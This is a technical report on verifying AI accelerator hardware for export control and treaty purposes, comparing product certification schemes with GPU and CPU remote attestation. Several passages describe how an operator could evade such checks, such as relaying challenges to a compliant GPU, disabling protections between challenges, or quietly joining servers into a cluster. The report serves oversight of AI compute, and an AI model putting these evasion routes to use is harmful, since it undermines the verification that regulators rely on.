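Certifying each version means that someone independent examines the actual change. This matters because a signed update can put hostile code on thousands of machines at once. In 2020, SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, discovered that intruders had hidden code in its validly signed updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. A treaty partner has a further reason to insist on examining each version if the chips' manufacturer is based in the rival country.

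The drawback is delay, because server firmware changes far too often for a validation as slow as the H100's to keep up. A full validation is slower than a revalidation, but vendors have to plan around both. In a talk, Lawlor (2025) advised developers of cryptographic software to prepare for vulnerability disclosures and the revalidation these might require. He said an automated validation system, intended to shorten reviews, was still in its pilot phase.

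To certify the update process, a laboratory examines how the vendor develops, tests, signs and releases updates, and how the product checks them before installation. The vendor can then release updates made this way under the existing certificate. *Proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management*, from the industry working group ISCI WG1, would add requirements of this sort to Common Criteria, for use in certifying both products and vendors' sites. The arguments for this approach are that updates reach operators sooner and that operators no longer have to choose between patching and keeping their certificate. Its weakness is that a laboratory's approval of a process is weak evidence that the vendor followed it for any particular update. Following the process may also not be enough. The SolarWinds intruders had compromised the company's build system, so the compromised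 updates went out through the normal release process.

The EUCC combines the two approaches. A vendor can have its update mechanism certified along with the product and then use it for certain patches:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it to the certification body and the certificate stays as it is.
- If the patch makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review.
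- If the patch repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor may distribute it while the laboratory carries out the re-evaluation.

The vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch. Other major changes have to go through the ordinary procedure first.

This arrangement seems the best available for a customer that wants to protect its data, because an unpatched critical vulnerability is usually more dangerous than a few weeks of unreviewed code. A treaty partner might reasonably disagree, because a few weeks could be enough for a prohibited training run. The partner could ask the vendor to deposit a copy of every release with a neutral laboratory. Examining the copy later would show what machines running that release had been able to do, although it could not undo a prohibited run.

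### One test for several models

Vendors sell servers in many variants, and testing each one fully would cost a great deal and reveal little more. NIAP therefore lets a vendor claim that two products are equivalent. The vendor and the evaluator agree on the claim and supply the evidence, and the validator and the scheme decide whether to accept it. The vendor can use the claim to cover several variants in one evaluation, or to add a later model to an existing certificate through assurance maintenance. The vendor cannot claim equivalence with a product whose certificate has expired.

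The equivalence analysis begins with the products as a whole. Products from different vendors are never equivalent, and a server is never equivalent to a laptop. Two servers count as equivalent if they differ only in functions that the profile doesn't cover. If the difference affects a covered function, the laboratory must test that function on both servers, and the vendor must list the differences and explain which matter.

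NIAP then compares the processors and firmware for each security requirement. The same firmware on equivalent processors passes without further work. If the firmware versions differ, the result depends on whether the security function follows the same path through the code on both machines. For example, some processors have built-in instructions for AES, a common encryption method. If the firmware uses those instructions on one server and a software routine on another, the laboratory must test encryption on both. If the firmware doesn't use the instructions on either server, one test can cover both.

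FIPS 140-3 similarly lets a vendor list several hardware modules on one certificate under certain conditions, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*. NIST groups the permitted differences between modules into categories, including storage devices, ports and field-replaceable accessories, and prescribes regression tests for them.

NIAP requires the security target to describe each evaluated configuration down to the processor's manufacturer, model number and microarchitecture version. These details identify a type of processor rather than an individual unit, so a server stays in its evaluated configuration if the operator replaces a failed GPU with another of the same model running the same firmware. If the spare is a revised model or has newer firmware, the vendor may need to establish equivalence before the certificate covers it. The operator cannot do this itself because it lacks the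 source code. An equivalence analysis cannot detect a counterfeit or tampered spare, because it compares designs without checking that the installed part matches its design.

### Replacing parts at scale

Naming individual parts in a product certificate is impractical because operators make too many repairs, although some proposals for treaty verification would have inspectors know every chip by its serial number. If a site has *N* accelerators and its operator replaces a fraction *r* of them each year, the operator makes an average of *N × r / 365* replacements a day.

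Failure rates give a rough idea of *r*. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2025) covers eleven months of records from two Meta clusters and reports 6.50 failures per thousand server-days in the larger cluster and 2.34 in the smaller one. Each server had eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A site with 100,000 accelerators in such servers would have 12,500 servers and about 81 failures a day at the higher rate, or 29 at the lower.

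Replacements are rarer than failures, because a restart fixes some faults and others are in cables, memory or network cards. If every failure required replacing one accelerator, *r* would be about 30% at the higher failure rate and 11% at the lower. If one failure in five does, *r* is about 6% at the higher rate, and the site replaces roughly 16 accelerators a day, or 6,000 a year. The one-in-five share is an assumption, and newer accelerators may fail more or less often than the A100, but the result scales in proportion to both the share and the failure rate.

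A certificate that listed serial numbers would need an amendment each time the operator replaced a unit. A single large data centre would request more amendments in a year than the 5,164 certificates that NIST had numbered in three decades of validating cryptographic modules, up to February 2026.

Delays in approving amendments would make things worse. If each approval took 30 days, about 490 accelerators would be awaiting approval at any time. If failures were spread at random across racks of 72, around 30% of the racks would contain at least one unapproved part. A regulator that refused to rely on a rack until all its parts were approved could not use almost a third of the site's certificates, even though the operator had only made ordinary repairs.

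A product certificate that covers the model, with software checking each device's digital certificate, is far more practical, because the software could easily handle sixteen new devices a day. A register of serial numbers could also keep up, but if the operator's staff entered the numbers by hand, the regulator would be relying on the operator to report its own changes.

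## How an accelerator measures and reports its configuration

The relying party needs attestation as well as a digital certificate to learn what a replacement GPU is running. The signed attestation report lists measurements. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash, so a checker can compare hashes instead of reading code.

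NVIDIA's H100 is a well-documented example, although much of its design is proprietary. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed independent account. It draws on NVIDIA's patents, talks and open-source driver code, and on experiments on a server with eight H100s.

### From the fused key to running firmware

The process begins with the identity key in the GPU's fuses, which only a security processor inside the chip can read. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks differ on which processor produces the signed report, but Gu and colleagues point out that this does not affect the user.

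When the GPU starts, its security processors check one another's firmware in sequence. The first checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the second, which manages the GPU's resources. The second then starts a third, which handles much of the confidential-computing work. Some boards add a separate security chip that also checks the first processor's firmware. This procedure, called secure boot, prevents an operator with an administrator's password from installing its own firmware, though the operator can still install a different NVIDIA release.

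The GPU also takes measurements as it starts. It uses some of the earliest ones, including the state of certain security fuses, to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key then signs a digital certificate for the attestation key. This ties the attestation key, which signs reports, to one physical chip and to the state in which that chip started.

### The random challenge

The checking software usually runs in a confidential virtual machine, a customer's share of a server that the processor encrypts and isolates from the operator. The H100's protected mode depends on this processor feature, which Intel sells as TDX and AMD as SEV. The software generates a random number, or nonce, and sends it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU puts the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key.

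The nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old report. Suppose an operator saves a good report on Monday, turns off the protections on Tuesday and receives a challenge with a new nonce on Wednesday. The saved report contains Monday's nonce, so the checker rejects it. If the nonce is 256 bits long, an operator that had stored a trillion old reports would have a chance of about 1 in 10^65 of having one with the right nonce. The relying party must choose the nonce, because an operator that chose its own could pick one for which it already had a report.

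A nonce does not prevent an operator from forwarding the challenge to a compliant GPU in another building and returning that GPU's fresh, genuine answer. A relying party would notice if it knew which GPU should answer, but not if it only checked that some NVIDIA GPU had answered. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) included this problem among the challenges the company has encountered. They want to bind separate components into one system so that nobody can relay an answer or substitute a part.

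### From the signed report to a verdict

The checker first establishes that the report comes from a genuine GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, it assembles a chain of five digital certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two and the driver supplies three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the checker uses its own copy of the root instead. It then verifies the signatures in the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. The checker sends a nonce with this query too, because an operator might otherwise replay an answer from before a revocation.

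Next, the checker uses the attestation certificate to verify the signature on the report. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU that starts it. The checker downloads signed files of reference values for those two versions from NVIDIA, which generates them when it builds each release. (Whether NVIDIA alone should approve them is a separate question.) The measurements pass if, for every record *i* that has reference values,

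*m_i ∈ R_i(d, b)*

where *m_i* is the hash that the GPU reported, *d* is the driver version, *b* is the VBIOS version, and *R_i(d, b)* is the set of values that NVIDIA allows for that record.

This formula uses the versions the GPU reports, so an old release can match its own reference values. A pass therefore shows that the GPU runs a release NVIDIA supports, which may be neither the newest nor the one a laboratory certified. The relying party has to read the version numbers as well as the overall result.

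A regulator should investigate a failed attestation before treating it as evidence of tampering, because there are other possible causes. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) by blowing fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and NVIDIA warns that attestation fails with drivers older than release 550.127.05, which don't recognise the change. Attestation may also fail when an operator runs a driver or VBIOS that confidential computing does not support. In that case, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the checker may find no reference file.

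The relying party can run the checker itself or send the report to NVIDIA's remote service. A local checker still contacts NVIDIA for revocation status and reference values, so a data centre with no internet connection would need another way to obtain them. When the operator is also the customer, as it would be at a national laboratory under a treaty, it controls the virtual machine where the checker runs and could alter the result. A treaty partner should therefore send its own nonce, collect the signed report and check it on its own computer.

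### What the report covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a verdict. The GPU's report and this verdict are much more useful for some of a regulator's questions than for others.

| Question about the machine | What attestation of the GPU provides |
|---|---|
| Is the GPU genuine, and which one is it? | The model, a unique identifier and the status of its digital certificates |
| What firmware is it running? | The VBIOS version and whether the measurements match |
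| What driver is it using? | The version, and measurements of at least part of the driver package |
| Are its protections on? | Fields for secure boot and debugging, and measurements of security settings |
| What is it connected to? | Optionally, its links to the switches that join GPUs |
| Where is it? | Nothing |
| Who is using it, and for what? | Nothing |

The entry for the driver probably covers only the GPU's part of the driver package. The package contains firmware for the GPU as well as programs that run on the ordinary processor. The GPU can measure the firmware when it loads, but it has no obvious way to measure programs in the processor's memory. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about this entry is titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The core of the driver on the processor side is open source, and anyone who controls the virtual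 machine can change it, as Gu and colleagues did to record the driver's traffic. To detect such a change, a relying party needs measurements from the processor.

It can also be hard to tell which part of the configuration changed. NVIDIA's reference files give many of the 64 records generic names, such as "Measurement_1". The first version of NVIDIA's remote verdict can list the numbers of the records that did not match, but an outsider would still need NVIDIA's help to learn whether record 12 concerns a security setting or a memory repair.

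The report covers only some network links. The optional field identifies connections between GPUs and NVLink switches, which carry NVIDIA's fast links between GPUs, but it does not describe the Ethernet network that joins servers and racks. Network cards and switches have their own firmware, and NVIDIA publishes separate reference files for them, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. A relying party could also collect attestations from those devices, but measuring a switch's firmware doesn't show where the switch's cables go. If an operator joined two halls into one cluster, every GPU could return the same measurements as before.

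Moving a GPU does not change its measurements. The chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would have kept their identity keys and could have passed the same checks in China. A regulator might notice that the reports came from a different internet address, but an operator can easily disguise that.

A workload's purpose is even harder to verify, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one can use identical firmware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat secure boot and confidential computing as one of six possible layers of verification. They think this layer could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used, for example if chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis. But they list getting from trusted system software to a verified account of the workload as an open research problem. They also warn that a state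 may not trust the chip's supplier.

### Security modes from Hopper to Vera Rubin

The mode greatly affects what an operator's administrators can reach. Gu and colleagues read every address in a 16-megabyte window through which the host controls an H100. The share of addresses that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. The researchers could not tell what those remaining addresses were for and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

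NVIDIA's list of verdict fields has no entry that names the mode, so the relying party has to infer it from the other results. For example, a GPU in the developers' mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA (2025). In the fully protected modes, the driver also accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag, but in the developers' mode the flag is already set.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a sequence in which programs run only after attestation succeeds. According to the release notes, however, a user can set the flag by hand. The flag therefore helps a customer avoid sending data to an unchecked GPU, but a regulator can't assume that a working GPU has passed attestation.

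The protected modes have expanded with each generation of hardware.

| Hardware | What one protected system can include | Traffic between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | One GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

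In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the server encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches in this mode, so a checker can verify the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs. A server can pass these checks even though someone who tapped the links between GPUs could read the data. That is acceptable for customers who trust the building's physical security, but less so for others.

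In Blackwell, the next generation, a GPU's model name is a poor guide to its protections. In August 2025, the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode with encrypted links, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month limited each protected virtual machine to one GPU and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA has since announced support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted links on the B200 and B300. A user reported in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that the eight-GPU arrangement worked with the 590 driver. The same B200 server could therefore gain encrypted links through a software update, or lose them if its operator went back to an older driver.

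NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin has the first protected environment that spans a whole rack. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection across the rack's GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches. The checker then has to attest dozens of components as one system, which Nertney and Gilson described in June 2026 as a challenge. Even if 72 GPUs pass individually, one of the answers might come from a GPU in another rack, so the checker also has to establish which parts belong together. It has to repeat this whenever a technician replaces one of them.

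### What AMD and Intel processors report

A GPU checker that runs on the server's processor is only as reliable as the virtual machine around it, so a relying party that uses one should attest the processor as well. AMD and Intel both provide signed reports for this purpose, but their reports treat settings differently.

Under AMD's specification for SEV-SNP, the current version of its protection, each report includes a field for platform settings. One bit shows whether simultaneous multithreading is on. This feature lets a processor core run two streams of instructions at once, which usually makes better use of the core. But the streams share parts of the core, so a hostile program in one may be able to infer secrets from the other by timing its own work. An operator can turn the feature on or off in the server's start-up settings. A customer can read the bit and decide whether to accept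 the risk, or set a policy in advance that forbids its virtual machine to run on a server with multithreading on.

The checker compares the security versions in an Intel TDX report with a list that Intel publishes, and gives the machine a status based on the result. "UpToDate" means that Intel knows of no missing update. "OutOfDate" means that the machine lacks security updates, perhaps because its operator postponed them. "ConfigurationNeeded" means that the updates are in place but the machine's settings may also need to change. This status gives the relying party a reason to ask about the settings, but doesn't prove that the operator has chosen an unsafe one.

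AMD's bit reports the multithreading setting itself, so it is more useful to a regulator that has its own rule about multithreading. Intel's status takes less specialist knowledge to use, but the regulator has to accept Intel's view of what counts as up to date. Because Intel reports several statuses rather than a plain pass or fail, a regulator could give an operator a month to fix an "OutOfDate" server but immediately cut off one with a revoked certificate.

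Intel offers a service that lets a relying party check the processor and GPU together. It verifies the TDX report itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one file. Intel signs the file, but the judgement about the GPU is still NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns no result, even for the processor.

### Flawed code and later changes

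Attestation shows that a machine loaded known code, but not that the code is free of flaws, because a hash identifies a program without testing it. Gu and colleagues, for example, found weaknesses in the H100's protected mode. The driver and the GPU exchange commands through memory that the host can read, and encrypt the contents of each command but not the surrounding labels or a table of memory addresses. An attacker on the host could find the table by scanning memory, then use the labels to guess what kind of command was passing. The researchers also recorded 4,394 data transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer, so timing could leak information too.

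These leaks are modest, since the researchers did not recover the encrypted data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. But the weaknesses were part of the system's normal design. A server with all of them could still have passed attestation, because its measurements would have matched NVIDIA's reference values.

The other limit is that the GPU measures firmware when it loads, and an operator might change something afterward. Makers offer several protections against this. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. Changing the mode also requires a reset, which destroys the keys that encrypt the GPU's traffic with the customer's virtual machine. The protected mode is also designed to wipe the GPU's memory before anyone else can use it.

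A customer with a running job still has some assurance after the first check, because the encrypted session breaks and the job stops if the operator resets the GPU to load other firmware or turn off protection. The customer can then attest the GPU again before sending more data. The assurance is weaker against an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running firmware, because that may not require a reset and would leave the start-up measurements unchanged. It also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which NVIDIA excludes from its claimed protections.

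NVIDIA also recommends regular attestation. This matters more to a regulator than to a customer, because a regulator has no running job that a reset would interrupt. If a regulator challenged a GPU at 9 a.m. and received a good report, the operator could reset the GPU at 10, run it unprotected until evening, and then restore the original settings. The next morning's report would have a new nonce but could otherwise be identical, because NVIDIA's list of verdict fields includes no count of resets and no record of earlier modes.

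## Matching a reported configuration to a certificate

A GPU that passes attestation is running a release that its manufacturer recognises, but a certifier may not have examined that release. In the overview of its attestation services, NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that a system is genuine, unmodified and working as intended, but these are NVIDIA's judgements about its own products. A certifier instead claims that a laboratory examined one version in stated settings.

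The two claims also differ in form, since a GPU reports hashes and a certificate names versions for human readers. Before software can match the two, someone has to state which hash belongs to the certified version. The vendor and the laboratory are the obvious candidates because both handled the exact firmware that was evaluated.

### Three possible results

Suppose a relying party receives a fresh report, with a valid signature, from the GPU it challenged. Let *M* be the combination of measurements and settings in the report. Let *E* be the set of combinations that a certificate in force covers, and *R* the set that the manufacturer recognises as its own. The comparison has three possible results:

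- The configuration is *evaluated* if *M* is in *E*.
- It is *genuine but not evaluated* if *M* is in *R* but not in *E*.
- It is *unknown* if *M* is in neither set, or if the report is too incomplete to tell.

"Evaluated" means that the version and the settings the hardware measures match the certificate. It does not show whether the site and its staff meet the certificate's assumptions.

The result "genuine but not evaluated" covers very different machines. A server gets it whether its operator has installed release 1.1, which repairs a flaw in the certified release 1.0, or gone back to release 0.9, which has that flaw and several more. A regulator should therefore check the version number before deciding what to do.

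An "unknown" result does not prove tampering, because a GPU with a repaired memory channel can also fail to match when its driver is too old. It helps if the software distinguishes the possible reasons. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed statements about a device, allows four outcomes for each comparison with a reference value: success, failure, not run and absent. If a regulator objected only to "failure", an operator could avoid an objection by stopping the comparison from running.

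The set *E* has to contain whole combinations. Suppose a laboratory examined a server with release 1.0 of its start-up firmware, management controller and GPU firmware, and later with release 1.1 of all three. If the certifier listed the permitted releases part by part, software would accept any of 2³ = 8 combinations, although the laboratory had examined only two. With ten parts, it would accept 1,024 combinations.

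Each result also applies only to the parts the certificate covers. Even if the firmware of an H100's cryptographic module matches its FIPS certificate, other measurements in the GPU's report may concern parts that nobody certified.

### Who supplies the values

IETF's *RFC 9334* gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. The attester is the device that produces the report, such as a GPU. The verifier is the software or service that checks the report, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly, and a reference value provider supplies the values the verifier compares the report against. The manufacturer typically fills the last two roles, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. NVIDIA is also the verifier for anyone who uses its remote service.

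The scheme has no separate role for certifiers, but a certification body could act as a reference value provider, since that role is not limited to manufacturers. It could publish *E* as a signed file of hashes, which a verifier could load alongside NVIDIA's files. The body would add the new combination to the file when it accepted a minor change and, when it revoked a certificate, remove the combinations that certificate covered.

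This seems the most direct way to connect attestation with certification, and it needs no new hardware. But the vendor or laboratory must supply the hashes, in a format that different verifiers can read. The IETF's proposed format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

The relying party can use different standards from the verifier's. Under the IETF's division of roles, the verifier's owner sets the rules for judging a device's report, and the relying party's owner sets the rules for using the result. A regulator could accept NVIDIA's judgement that a release is genuine and add a rule, such as allowing operators to run a security release for up to 60 days before a certifier accepts it.

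The report's route also matters. In what the IETF calls the passport model, the device sends its report to a verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can store and show to several relying parties, such as the regulator. An operator could keep showing a good result after turning off the protections, unless the regulator insisted on a more recent one. In the background-check model, the device sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. This suits a regulator better because the regulator can choose the verifier and issue a fresh challenge each time.

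In the IETF's terms, a server with eight accelerators is a composite device. Each accelerator signs its own report, and one component, the lead attester, collects the reports and sends them on with a description of the whole machine. If the reports were sent separately, an attacker could replace a bad one with a good one from another device. The Entity Attestation Token prevents this by letting the lead attester enclose the other signed reports in its own. But an operator who controls the lead attester can still enclose a report from an accelerator in another building, so the regulator needs attestation of the lead attester too.

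### Pointers to a certificate

The Entity Attestation Token has a field for digital letters of approval, which are documents describing certifications the device has received, such as one based on Common Criteria. The token contains a label for the certified platform and the address of a registrar that stores the letter, and the relying party uses both to fetch the letter. The field can point to several letters, so one token could refer to separate certificates for a GPU's cryptographic module and for the server around it.

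Usually the verifier adds this field and signs the token, which is better than leaving it to the device because the verifier can look up the certificate's current status. The IETF forbids verifiers to add a letter unless the device has received the certification, but the rule doesn't cover the device's current settings. A verifier could arguably add a letter for a server whose operator has turned off the protected mode, since the product once received its certificate. The relying party therefore has to read the letter together with the measurements. It should also fetch the letter each time rather than keep a copy, so that it can notice a withdrawal, though this works only if the registrar promptly removes or marks withdrawn letters.

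The processor designer Arm has a security design for chips, called the Platform Security Architecture (PSA), that lets a device report its own certification reference. *RFC 9783* describes the PSA token, which can include this reference. The reference combines a 13-digit product number with a five-digit version and leads to an entry in a certification database. The chip's root of trust signs the token, so software elsewhere on the device can't alter the reference.

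The reference identifies a class of chip and its root of trust. New application software changes the measurements in the token but not the class of chip, so the reference can stay the same. A chip could also keep reporting its reference after the certification body had revoked the certificate. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, took over the scheme in August 2025. Under its rules, *PSA Certified Governance* (2025), each certification body reports its revoked and withdrawn certificates once a year. A verifier that waited for the report could rely on an invalid certificate for months, so it would do better to check the database each time.

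The certification reference in a PSA Certified token is optional. When it is missing, the verifier can find the right entry from other fields, such as the one that identifies the design of the root of trust. PSA Certified is a scheme for small connected devices and is unlikely to be used for AI accelerators, but the same method would work for them now. A regulator could keep a table that links the H100 and a particular firmware version to FIPS certificate 5446, without waiting for NVIDIA to add anything to its reports.

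### Reviews of a particular firmware file

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme that identifies firmware by its hash. Under the group's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE, 2023), a device's vendor hires an approved reviewer to read the source code and check the design. The reviewer then signs a short machine-readable report that contains the firmware's hash and lists the vulnerabilities found, with a severity score for each. A verifier can use the hash directly if the device calculates its measurement over the same data.

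SAFE has three scopes. The narrowest covers the code and architecture, the next adds the boundaries between components, and the widest adds physical attacks. A regulator worried about the operator would want the widest scope. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the review company NCC Group, describes injecting faults into a device's main chip to bypass the checks on its firmware. It took only a short time to show that such attacks were plausible.

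A SAFE report is not a product certificate. Kondziela and colleagues explain that a review has no pass or fail result and that the vendor decides whether to publish the report. The vendor may also delay disclosure of a hard-to-fix vulnerability, typically for up to 90 days, and omit it from the report until then. But the Open Compute Project's website calls a reviewed device an "approved product", which a buyer could easily mistake for a pass. A companion standard, S.O.L.I.D., may bring SAFE reports closer to certificates. S.O.L.I.D. has set out security requirements for particular kinds of device since January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

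Any change to the firmware produces a new hash, so the old report no longer applies. SAFE requires a review of every production version, and follow-up reviews focus on what the vendor has changed. This handles updates well, but settings can change without changing the firmware file or its hash, so a server could be running reviewed firmware with its protected mode off.

The programme sets out no procedure for withdrawing a report that a reviewer has already signed. It can suspend or drop the reviewer, for example for losing control of a signing key or endorsing firmware with built-in passwords, but a regulator would need its own list of reports that it no longer accepts.

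SAFE is meant for data-centre devices, including GPUs, but it is unclear whether any maker of AI accelerators has published a report on a whole accelerator. NCC Group (2023) published a review, done for Microsoft, of a component that accelerators could contain: Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities and reported that Caliptra's developers addressed them before publication. An accelerator with the same version of Caliptra would have a reviewed root of trust, but the review would not cover the rest of the chip.

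### Digital certificates for individual machines

A platform certificate covers one machine, whereas product certificates and SAFE reports cover a type of product. It is a digital certificate that can list the machine's parts by manufacturer, model and serial number, but it is not an assessment of the machine's security. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines the format, published version 2.1 in January 2026.

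The machine's manufacturer typically signs the first certificate, which describes the machine as it left the factory. If a reseller or another company later changes a part, it can issue a delta certificate, which records the change and refers to the original certificate. An earlier version of the specification, Trusted Computing Group's *Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), lets a part's entry refer to that part's own certificate, so a GPU's entry could in principle lead to a certificate for the GPU.

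Anyone, including the operator, may issue a delta certificate. The verifier decides which issuers to trust, and the relying party can set the rules for that decision. A regulator that accepts deltas signed by the operator is relying on the operator's own account of what it changed. The regulator could instead require a signature from the manufacturer's technician, or compare the new part listed in the delta with the identity that the part reports.

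According to the 2020 version, the manufacturer might revoke a platform certificate if someone compromised the authority that issued it, or if a technician replaced the security chip it ties the machine to. Ordinary repairs don't call for revocation, because a delta certificate can record them. The platform certificate isn't expected to expire during the machine's normal life, so it can outlast the product certificate for the same server by years, and a relying party has to check the two separately.

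The Trusted Computing Group's *Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs (PRCR)* applies the format to servers as well as office PCs. It is meant for buyers who want to know whether anyone altered a machine on its way from the factory, and whether a reseller's changes are authentic. A regulator that distrusts the owner can use the same files, but must make sure the owner doesn't control the comparison software. Software for the format exists, and the US National Security Agency's *Profile Matrix* documents support for both base and delta certificates. A server maker could list its GPUs among the parts, but it is less clear how many makers of AI servers do so, or whether any accelerator comes with a platform certificate of its own.

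### Five changes to one server

In this hypothetical example, a server with eight accelerators has a Common Criteria certificate. The certificate covers release 1.0 of the server's firmware, the accelerators' firmware and the driver, with protected mode on. Its assumptions are that the hall is locked and the administrators are honest. NIAP's profile would not produce quite this certificate, because it leaves out drivers, but a regulator might commission a profile that includes them. The certifier has published the hashes of the evaluated combination. The operator then makes five changes, each starting from the certified state.

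| Change | What the certificate supports | What attestation shows | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver update | Nothing about the new release until the certification body accepts it | Genuine but not evaluated | The vendor's analysis of the change |
| Switch out of protected mode | Nothing while the mode is off | Unknown, or no usable report | Records of resets and of what ran meanwhile |
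| Replacement of an accelerator by the same model | The same claims as before, if the firmware matches | Evaluated, with one new identity | A delta certificate and proof of where the old part went |
| Link to 100 other servers | Claims about each certified server, none about the cluster | A separate result for each server | Cabling and network records |
| Move abroad | The same claims, if the new site meets the assumptions | Evaluated, as before | Proof of location, and inspections of the site and the machine |

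The driver update is the most routine of these changes and the most likely to improve security. The regulator can see from the GPU's report that the release is genuine, but it needs measurements from the processor to check the part of the driver that runs there. The regulator may also have to update its own software. For one protected mode on GPUs of the H100's generation, NVIDIA requires version 2.5.0 or later of the checker that runs on the customer's machine.

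Leaving drivers out of the certificate, as NIAP does, would not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA's driver package also contains GPU firmware, which may be inside the evaluation boundary. An administrator who updates only the "driver" could therefore unknowingly replace certified code. The vendor's analysis should list every file the update changes, including those for the GPU.

The firmware may still be release 1.0 after the operator turns off protected mode. Some of the certified functions, such as the check on firmware signatures, probably still work, but the regulator would have to establish that from the design. An operator with a good reason for the change, such as debugging, can announce it in advance and keep logs of the work.

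It is harder to detect an operator that turns protection off without notice and restores it before the next challenge, because both results are "evaluated". The Entity Attestation Token has an optional field that counts how many times a device has started, but NVIDIA's verdict does not include it. If the count rose from 41 to 43 between two reports, the regulator would know that the device had restarted twice, though not why, and could ask the operator to explain both restarts.

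The certificate accommodates a replacement accelerator of the same model, provided that the new one runs the evaluated firmware. A spare that has been on a shelf for a year may have older firmware. In the protected mode just mentioned, an H100 needs firmware 1.8.0 or later, so a technician might have to update an older spare before it could run protected work. If operators replace about 6% of accelerators a year, an eight-accelerator server needs only one delta certificate roughly every two years.

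The regulator also needs to know what happened to the removed part. A GPU removed for a minor fault keeps its identity key, and someone could repair it and use it elsewhere. It could also answer challenges on behalf of its old server if the regulator's list still included it. A receipt from the manufacturer for the returned part would address most of this risk, and the regulator should delete the old identity from its list when it adds the new one.

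Linking the server to a hundred others doesn't change any machine's firmware or settings, so all 101 servers could return "evaluated" if the others have certificates too. But nobody has evaluated the cluster, and the new network may violate an assumption in the certificate. For example, the vendor may have assumed that only trusted machines would connect to the server.

This change may matter most to a regulator concerned with large training runs. If each accelerator matches NVIDIA's training rate for a Rubin GPU, 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second, eight of them would take about 413 days to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, while 808 would take about four days. Real jobs run below the peak rate, so both runs would take longer, but the operator would still have shortened the run by a factor of about a hundred without changing any measurement. To detect the change, the regulator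 would have to inspect the cables, the switch settings, or records of traffic between the servers.

When a server moves abroad, the regulator's evidence about the old site's locked hall and administrators doesn't apply to the new site. Someone has to inspect the new hall and find out who runs the server. The regulator also has to consider tampering during the move, because NIAP's assumption about tampering covers the time before the original delivery, not a later trip. If the regulator has a platform certificate and any deltas, it can compare the list of parts before and after the move, although this could miss an added device that doesn't report itself.

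The Entity Attestation Token has an optional field for latitude and longitude, which might reveal the move. But the position may be hours old, and NVIDIA's verdict doesn't include a position. Proof of location has to come from another source, such as an inspector's visit or timed signals from known servers. The authorities in the new country may also recognise the evaluation only up to EAL 2, even though the server and its settings are the ones the laboratory examined.

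## Tamper evidence when the operator holds the hardware

A server's certificate usually depends on a guarded building and honest administrators. The operator provides both, which is a problem for an export official or treaty partner who wants to check the operator's conduct.

### The trusted-operator problem

A certifier assumes the operator's good conduct when supporting claims about the server. If a regulator then cites the certificate as evidence of that conduct, the reasoning is circular, because the only basis for it is the certifier's assumption.

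NIAP assumes that administrators act in the interests of the platform's owner and follow the organisation's security policy. This rules out disloyal staff, but it doesn't protect outsiders from the owner. If the owner decides to break an export condition and tells an administrator to turn off a protection, an administrator who obeys arguably still meets the assumption, because the owner writes the policy.

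The regulator can still use part of the certificate. Each security claim *s* depends on a set of assumptions, *A(s)*. If *O* is the set of assumptions that the operator could make false, the regulator can keep every claim for which

*A(s) ∩ O = ∅*

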